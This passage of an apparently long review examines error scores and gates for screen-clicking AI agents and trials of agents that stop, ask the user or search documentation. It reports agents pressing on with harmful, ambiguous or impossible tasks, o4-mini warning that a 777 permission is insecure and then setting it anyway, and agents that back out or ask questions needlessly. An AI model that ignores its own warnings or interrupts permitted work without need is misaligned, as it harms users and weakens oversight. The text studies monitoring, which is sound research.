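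Setting the threshold is also harder than ranking the clicks. Kumar and colleagues used the calibration clicks to turn each score into a probability of error, as a builder would want to do. For some density and probe methods on OSWorld-G, these probabilities were off by more than 0.40 on average. The methods that ranked clicks best within the family did not have this problem.

A builder might also want the score to be highest for the worst mistakes. In 14 of the 16 pairings, the best method for spotting wrong clicks was not the best for ranking them by severity. But ARGUS defines severity as the click's distance from the target's centre divided by the target's size, which is a poor guide to harm. In the photo editor, clicking "delete" instead of "hide" has a severity of 36 ÷ 32, or about 1.1, while clicking the middle of the harbour picture has a severity of about 27 and probably does nothing.

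The researchers also drew a circle around each click, sized to contain the target's centre 90% of the time. For POINTS-GUI on OSWorld-G, the circle needed a radius of 743 pixels. When they used the error score to shrink the circle for clicks that looked safer, the average radius fell to 481 pixels. In the photo editor, a circle of that size around the hide icon covers the other two icons and the whole list of layers.

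### The most stable family

Kumar and colleagues conclude that density and probe methods are the most stable family across open models, and the results mostly support this. A density or probe method was the best of the 27 methods in 13 of 16 pairings. The best density or probe method never scored below 0.76, while the best sampling method ranged from 0.51 to 0.82 and the best form of stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.72. Moving from the small Qwen to the large one on ScreenSpot-Pro lowered the sampling family's average by 0.277 and the density and probe family's by 0.012.

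The family's average AUROC, however, was the highest in only one pairing, because plain Mahalanobis and another distance method pull it down. Only the two classifiers and the relative distance were stable. Which of these three did best also varied, so a builder would still need marked clicks from their own agent to choose among them.

### From open models to commercial ones

Methods that ranked high on one test tended to rank high on others, so a builder may be able to choose a method on one test and use it on another. Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC for each pairing of model and test, then compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The correlation averaged 0.79 between tests for the same model, and reached 0.969 for POINTS-GUI between OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. It averaged 0.69 between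 models on the same test. Some of this agreement arises because plain Mahalanobis does poorly nearly everywhere and the 27 methods include two pairs with identical results.

The rankings did not carry over to commercial models. The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't expose hidden states, so outsiders can't use any of the density and probe methods. Scores based on attention or on digit probabilities are also unavailable. The eight remaining methods use repeated clicks, reworded instructions, altered screenshots or stated confidence.

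The researchers ran these eight methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared the rankings with those for the large Qwen on the same four tests. The average correlation over the 12 comparisons was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37. Individual correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.88. Four were statistically significant, two positive and two negative. The shorter list of methods doesn't explain the low average, because the same eight gave an average correlation of 0.62 among the open models.

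Among the commercial models, Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.966 on ScreenSpot-V2, the highest in the study, but Claude's had 0.478 on OSWorld-G. Gemini got only 44.7% of ScreenSpot-V2 right, compared with 88.3% for the small Qwen, so many of its misses probably came from how it wrote coordinates. This unusual kind of error may partly explain its high AUROC. In half of the 12 pairings, the best method was the share of repeated clicks that landed near the main one.

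The companies can read their own models' hidden states, so they could train such probes themselves. Outsiders need a substitute, but the results for open models give little guidance on which to pick.

### No new interfaces in the test

ARGUS does not show that any of these scores would predict wrong clicks in an unfamiliar program, because its calibration clicks come from the same benchmark as its test clicks. A probe for OSWorld-G, for example, is trained on a fifth of OSWorld-G, with clicks labeled as right or wrong. A newly installed program, such as a clinic's new booking system, has no labeled clicks to train on.

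Kumar and colleagues describe a change of test as an out-of-distribution shift, but they carry only the ranking of methods from one test to another and fit new probes on each test. They name training a probe on one test and using it on another as a natural follow-up. They have released the fitted probes, so this experiment would be easy to run.

Work on text suggests that probes would lose accuracy on unfamiliar interfaces. Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with probes trained on right and wrong answers. On question sets from the probes' training mix, the two were within 3 AUROC points of each other on average. On a question set that neither was trained on, the semantic entropy probes were ahead by 2 to 10 points. One explanation they offer is that a probe trained on correctness picks up quirks of its training set, such as a subject the model happens to be bad at.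 Similarly, a probe trained on clicks might learn to associate one program's toolbar with errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested SAPLMA and other probes on reworked versions of their statements, and concluded that the internal signs of truth depend on superficial resemblance.

An error score can't replace a novelty detector either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model's uncertainty measures only how unsure it is among the answers it was trained to give. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane "dog" with full confidence. In the same way, an agent may be confident that the photo editor's slashed square means "hide". Distance-based scores can also fail. When they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with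 an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats.

The clearest evidence that a novelty score can help predict bad output comes from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They trained a model to summarise BBC articles, had people rate its summaries, and measured how well two scores ranked the summaries by quality, using Kendall's τ (0 for no relation, 1 for perfect agreement).

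| Score | BBC articles only | BBC mixed with other news, Reddit posts and chats |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| The model's own word probabilities | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Both combined by adding their percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On familiar articles, the distance had almost no relation to quality. When unfamiliar material was included, it predicted quality better than the other single score, and combining the two worked better still. ARGUS resembles the middle column, since every click comes from the same test as the reference clicks. The right-hand column is the relevant case for a new program, but no one has tested it with clicks. A distance score would also be less useful for agents like GPT-5.4, which succeeded equally often in familiar and invented programs, whereas the summariser did worse on unfamiliar text.

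Ranking methods by AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold for blocking a click. Suppose right clicks score about 2 and wrong ones about 6 in familiar programs, so the builder blocks clicks that score above 4. If every score is 5 points higher in a new program, the AUROC is unchanged but the system blocks every click. *SafeGround* (2026) uses the spread of repeated clicks to calibrate its threshold in advance with a statistical guarantee, but such guarantees hold only while new clicks resemble the calibration clicks. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) calls PACE, a newer relative of the Peak Sharpness Score that also works from coordinate digits, "not a standalone deployment certificate."

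Each test in ARGUS is a single click with no chance to look again. GPT-5.4 got 36.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro right under these rules, but 85.4% with a tool that lets it crop and enlarge the screenshot repeatedly. A score fitted to the errors in ARGUS would therefore be fitted largely to errors that a working agent avoids. A working agent also makes many clicks in a row. If a gate fires on 10% of correct clicks and the false alarms are independent, it will interrupt 88% of flawless 20-click tasks at least once.

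## Trials of agents that stop, ask or look again

A warning sign is useful only if the agent's response to it helps. The agent can back out, ask the user or look for more information, and a false alarm causes a different problem in each case. Researchers have tried all three, mostly in response to signs other than novelty.

### What agents do by default

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, built BLIND-ACT to measure how often agents press on when they should stop. It has 90 tasks on OSWorld's desktop, 30 of each of three kinds:

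- The instruction looks harmless until the agent opens the files. In one task the user asks it to post the contents of a text file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- The instruction leaves something out. The user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies a folder, but the folder has two scripts, and agents often pick one by its name and delete every file.
- The instruction contradicts itself or can't be carried out, such as a request for a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk.

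Nine models attempted the tasks, eight of them with both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. Another model then judged whether each agent had intended to continue anyway and whether it had carried out the action.

| Kind of task | Pressed on | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible | 87.4% | 28.9% |
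| All | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 4 kept going least often, on 63.3% of tasks, while GPT-5 kept going on 85.5%. Small models did less damage only because they were less capable. Llama-3.2-11B, for example, kept going on 88.8% of tasks but finished the job in 17.7%.

These rates don't describe ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably caused the behaviour. The judge also slightly over-reported it. Compared with human labels on 48 runs, the judge found every case of pressing on, but about 9% of the cases it flagged were wrong. Since every task contains a trap, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score, so BLIND-ACT can't measure needless stopping.

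The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Telling agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average rate from 80.8% to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before each step lowered it to 61.4%. The share of tasks in which agents carried out the bad action fell from 41.3% to about 30% with the first prompt and 27% with the second. Claude Opus 4 improved most, from 63.3% to 21.1% with the reflective prompt, while a small Qwen model got slightly worse.

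Some agents noticed a problem and went ahead. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that a permission setting of 777, which lets anyone read and change a file, was insecure and recommended 700, then typed 777 anyway. A safeguard that relies on the agent to act on its own warning would fail here, but a separate program that blocks the action until a check passes would avoid this weakness.

### Backing out when the evidence is missing

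Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained a phone agent to back out when the screen doesn't support the next step. They took recorded steps from AndroidControl and AITZ and altered some of them by covering or repainting part of the screenshot or changing the instruction. On these "traps", the right response is to press Back or Home, or to end the task. The trigger for backing out is therefore missing or contradictory evidence, and the main test does not depend on whether the app is new.

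The agent, Faithful-Agent, started as the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. It first learned by imitating correct responses. In a second stage, it attempted each step eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that did better than the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Pressing Back is either right or wrong, so all eight attempts often earn the same reward. With this formula, every advantage is then 0 and the agent learns nothing. Hu and colleagues solved this by adding two imaginary attempts to each group, one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. When all eight real attempts earn 1, the average becomes 0.9 and the standard deviation 0.3, so each real attempt has an advantage of 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or 0.33, before a further rescaling.

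Fifteen percent of the reward depends on whether the action matches the agent's stated intention, which is where o4-mini went wrong. Measured by a simple keyword rule, the action contradicted the reasoning on 59.29% of the untrained model's steps and 17.17% of the final agent's.

| Stage | Right on traps | Right on ordinary steps | Backed out needlessly | Failed to back out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
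| Before training | 13.88% | 60.38% | 5.24% | 57.75% |
| After imitation | 71.20% | 60.59% | 10.36% | 17.87% |
| After both stages | 80.21% | 65.62% | 5.15% | 8.86% |

The last column covers only traps where the agent should have ended the task. Imitation alone doubled the agent's needless retreats. The second stage brought them back to the original level and further reduced the number of missed traps. The final agent was therefore better at telling traps from other steps.

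However, the agent had trained on the same kinds of spoiled screen and the same two collections used to test it. Hu and colleagues also trained it on one collection and tested it on the other, which is closer to what an agent faces in new software.

| Trained on | Tested on | Right on traps, before and after | Right on ordinary steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AITZ | AndroidControl | 16.76% → 51.74% | 61.53% → 50.67% |
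| AndroidControl | AITZ | 7.54% → 76.73% | 53.27% → 35.10% |

The agent still caught many more traps, but it lost 11 and 18 points on ordinary steps. It also chose the right type of action, such as a click or a swipe, less often than before training (68.23% against 85.66% in the first test). A plausible explanation is that the agent was pressing Back on good screens that looked different from its training data, but needless retreats weren't counted separately in this test.

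*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining and requires the agent to assess, before it acts, whether the instruction makes sense and whether the screen supports it. Across five agents, the method significantly raised success on conflicting instructions, while performance on normal tasks stayed about the same.

### Asking the user

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained an agent to classify each screen before acting. If the screen is normal, the agent acts. It must ask the user a question if the system has a problem, such as a lost connection; if the action is sensitive, such as giving an app the phone's location; if the instruction leaves out information; or if several options would satisfy the instruction. Once the user has answered, the agent must act without asking again about that step.

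The triggers are system faults, sensitive content and missing information. Wu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots from phones, computers, tablets and websites, and about 60% of them called for a question. Existing agents classified 46.52% to 60.96% of the test screens correctly, and the best trained version classified 80.21% correctly. The table shows the share of correct actions for Qwen2.5-VL-32B before and after training. The number of test screens is calculated from the published percentages.

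| Kind of screen | Test screens | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid options | 42 | 9.52% | 47.62% |
| Missing information | 14 | 14.29% | 73.21% |
| System problem | 22 | 36.36% | 84.09% |
| Sensitive action | 27 | 77.78% | 94.12% |
| Normal | 82 | 60.98% | 70.12% |

The gains are large, but some rows cover very few screens. The trained agent's published overall figure (73.83%) is also inconsistent with these rows, which average about 70% when weighted by number of screens.

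Wu and colleagues don't report how often the agent asked needlessly. The last row is the best available evidence. If the scoring treats a question on a normal screen as a wrong action, frequent needless questions should have lowered that figure, but it rose by 9 points. The agent still failed on about 30% of normal screens, and some of those failures may have been questions.

In the photo editor, this agent would probably classify the screen as normal. The instruction to hide the boat layer is clear, nothing is broken, and hiding a layer isn't sensitive. None of the four situations covers an icon that the agent has misread.

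Two other projects provide less evidence about needless questions. Hao, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent*, describe a phone agent that asks the user when several options fit, such as how sweet a coffee should be. They give an example of this but left the asking component out of every scored test. Nayak, Nazeer and colleagues (2026), in *GUI agent*, look for screens with sensitive content on which an agent should hand control to the user. Their model starts from one recorded task and invents further requests for the same app, which an agent tries out in an Android emulator. The training reward favours requests unlike the earlier ones, but only as a way to find more sensitive screens. They intend the results to help engineers teach agents when to hand over. They did not test the hand-over itself, so they report no false-alarm rate.

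### Looking up the answer

An agent that doesn't know a program can also consult its documentation without interrupting anyone. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, built this into a desktop agent called VLAA-GUI. When the agent is unsure how to do something and expects a tutorial to exist, it sends a "how to" question to a language model with web search and receives a short written guide.

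In one task, the user wanted the slide numbers in a presentation changed to red. The agent changed one master slide, the template that other slides copy, and declared the task finished. A separate check rejected this because the number on the screen was still grey. The agent then searched, and the guide it found had instructions to repeat the change for every master slide. The agent then located a second one that it had overlooked.

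This trigger is the closest of these to detecting novelty, because it fires when the agent finds a workflow unfamiliar. But the agent judges for itself whether it needs help, without a novelty score, so it won't search when it is confidently wrong. The table gives success rates with and without the search tool.

| Benchmark and main model | Step limit | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|---|
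| Windows Agent Arena, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 60.4% | 49.4% |
| Windows Agent Arena, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 61.0% | 53.9% |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 63.14% | 62.54% |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 68.77% | 65.82% |
| OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.67% | 70.04% |

Search helped agents complete 17 more of the 154 Windows tasks at the 50-step limit. On OSWorld, it helped them complete between about 2 and 11 more of the 361 tasks.

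Han and colleagues don't count needless searches. On 60 OSWorld tasks, adding search to a plain version of the agent raised the recorded amount of text the models processed by about a third. It also cut the average number of actions per task from 16.80 to 12.70, probably because the agent spent less time trying things out. The score rose from 65.05% to 68.86%, or about two tasks, which could be chance.

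Search helps only if someone has written about the program. The programs an agent is least likely to know, such as a new clinic booking system or a private warehouse program, may have no public tutorial.

### The base-rate problem

Problems were much more common in these tests than they are in ordinary use. Traps made up 42% of the steps in Hu and colleagues' test, and more than half of the VeriOS test screens called for the agent to ask a question.

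Take the opening section's agent again, with 20 mistakes in 1,000 steps, and suppose that all 20 are misread controls. This time the gate is much better. It catches 95% of them and fires on only 5% of the other steps:

real alarms = 0.95 × 20 = 19

false alarms = 0.05 × 980 = 49

Only 19 of the gate's 68 alarms (28%) are real. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in a 30-step task without any trouble is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

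These rates are optimistic for a gate that looks for misread controls. Faithful-Agent came close, with 91% of traps caught and 5.15% needless retreats, but its traps included screens with parts blotted out. If the scores of right and wrong clicks are normally distributed with equal spread, catching 95% of wrong clicks with 5% false alarms takes an AUROC of about 0.99. The best classifiers in ARGUS averaged about 0.82. Under the same assumption, a classifier with that AUROC would flag about 64% of right clicks in order to catch 95% of wrong ones.

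The share of alarms that are false rises as agents improve. If the agent misreads only 2 controls in 1,000 steps, the same gate raises about 50 false alarms for 2 real ones. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 1.9% for half of the alarms to be real. It would have to fall to 0.35% for the gate to interrupt only one in ten trouble-free 30-step tasks.

A low share of real alarms doesn't make a gate useless, because it also matters what each response costs. Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if

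(chance that the alarm is real) × (harm prevented) > (cost of responding)

When 28% of alarms are real, responding is justified if the harm from a mistake is at least 3.6 times the burden of the response. A question that takes 20 seconds of the user's time is worth asking when a mistake would waste more than about 72 seconds. Opening the wrong menu wastes less than that, but losing the boat layer could waste an hour. If the agent can instead check by itself in two seconds, the check is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than about 7 seconds.

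### Checks in the photo editor

The agent has several ways to find out what the three unnamed icons do before it presses one.

| Response | Cost | What the agent might learn | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover over the icon | a mouse movement and a screenshot | a tooltip that reads "Delete layer" | the icon has no tooltip |
| Open the Layer menu | a click and a screenshot | "Hide layer" and "Delete layer" in words | the menu lacks the command |
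| Zoom in | an enlarged screenshot | that the square has a slash through it | the agent still thinks a slash means "hide" |
| Ask the user | the user's attention | which icon hides the layer | the user approves without looking |

The menu is probably the best of these, since the agent can choose "Hide layer" there without using the icon. Hover text is less dependable than it seems, because browsers often take a control's accessible name from its tooltip, so a web icon without a name is likely to have no standard tooltip either. Zooming helps with small details, as it did for GPT-5.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro, but here the agent has to learn what the icon means.

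In the 1,000-step example, taking two extra actions to check each of the 68 alarms would add 136 actions, or 14%, without interrupting the user. Suppose these checks settle four out of five alarms, whether real or false. If the agent asks the user about all of the roughly 14 that remain, the chance of interrupting a trouble-free 30-step task falls from 79% to 26%. If only one in ten of the remaining alarms involves a click that could do lasting damage, and the agent asks only about those, the user gets one or two questions in 1,000 steps.

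The agent can't rely on its own reading of an icon to decide which clicks are dangerous, because it may have misread the icon. The rule has to consider what the control might do if the agent is wrong. For example, an unnamed icon above a list of layers might well delete one. The agent could also save a copy of the file first, so that a wrong click does no lasting harm. For any real deployment, Han and colleagues recommend a way to roll back changes and confirmation before irreversible actions.

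### The case for cheap checks

Weak warning signs suit responses that use little computing, because a false alarm then wastes little. Several trials are consistent with this. Search raised VLAA-GUI's success rate without the agent asking the user anything. Passing the steps GEM flagged to a stronger model raised the share of correct actions, as did the re-grounding check when the screen and the tree disagreed. Hao and colleagues tested a check in which the agent compares the screens before and after a click and, if the click achieved nothing, goes back and tries another element. Adding this check to an agent that already filtered out irrelevant elements raised success on AndroidWorld from 43.5% to 47.8%, a gain of about five of the 116 tasks. The check works when the agent opens the wrong menu, but it would come too late if the agent had already saved and closed a file.

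However, even simple checks can add actions and model calls. VLAA-GUI also includes a planner that checks whether the task is finished. On the 60 OSWorld tasks, adding only this planner raised the average number of actions from 16.80 to 27.32 and at least tripled the number of model calls, for a gain of about 2 points. With a limit of 50 steps, Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.00% on OSWorld without the planner and 63.14% with it. At 100 steps, the planner helped slightly.

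A check also has to add new information. When Tao and colleagues had a model look again at a crop around its first guess, it became more confident in its wrong answers. A tooltip or menu is a better source of new information because it contains words the developer wrote. But I know of no trial that tests hovering or opening menus in response to a weak sign such as a missing name, so the figure of four in five alarms settled is a guess.

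### The case for and against asking

Some information is available only from the user. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) argues that when a phone agent needs confirmation, deciding for the user is usually worse than pausing. In *MemU-Bench* (2026), where instructions leave out details such as the time for an alarm, letting the agent ask raised its success rate from 13.6% to 39.0%, but its efficiency score fell from 0.72 to 0.62 because asking took extra steps.

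Agents often ask needless questions, though. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users gave computer-use agents tasks without stating all the requirements. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of the information-seeking runs (23.0% and 11.8%). Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about requirements the user had left out, 53% were about requirements the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to the requirements.

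A needless question can also make a task fail. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed. The same request succeeded when the agent asked nothing. On phones, *iPrefBench* (2026) found that adding a phase for clarifying questions raised task success but lowered the share of questions that were necessary.

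Frequent prompts also lead people to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write code and manage files. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't show what the action would do.

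Neither source measures how attention declines as prompts accumulate. The survey is small and relies on self-reports, and reports of trouble leave out the sessions in which automatic approval caused none. Still, both suggest that a gate can prevent far fewer mistakes than it flags. If users examined only 3 in 16 alarms, the gate with 68 alarms would prevent fewer than 4 of the 20 mistakes. A less sensitive gate that catches half of the mistakes and has a 1% false alarm rate would fire about 20 times, and would prevent 10 mistakes if users examined every alarm properly.

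Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust in the agent. A system that treats each click on "Allow" as consent would ask less and less often about actions nobody has examined.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of reducing the number of permission prompts. Always allowing an action ends the interruptions but quietly widens what the agent may do. Only asking about risky actions alone is claimed by its proponents to combine few prompts with good security, and according to the paper no product had adopted it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now comes close with an Auto Mode in which the model decides whether to ask. In the survey, 14 of the 16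 users said they would use such a mode only for low-stakes tasks.

The wording of the question also matters. A user has no basis for answering "May I click at (1488, 136)?", and *AmbiBench* (2026) counts requests to confirm a routine click as ineffective. In the photo editor, the agent could instead show an enlarged picture of the slashed square and ask whether it hides the layer or deletes it. A user who knows the program can answer that quickly, and there is no "Allow" button to press out of habit.
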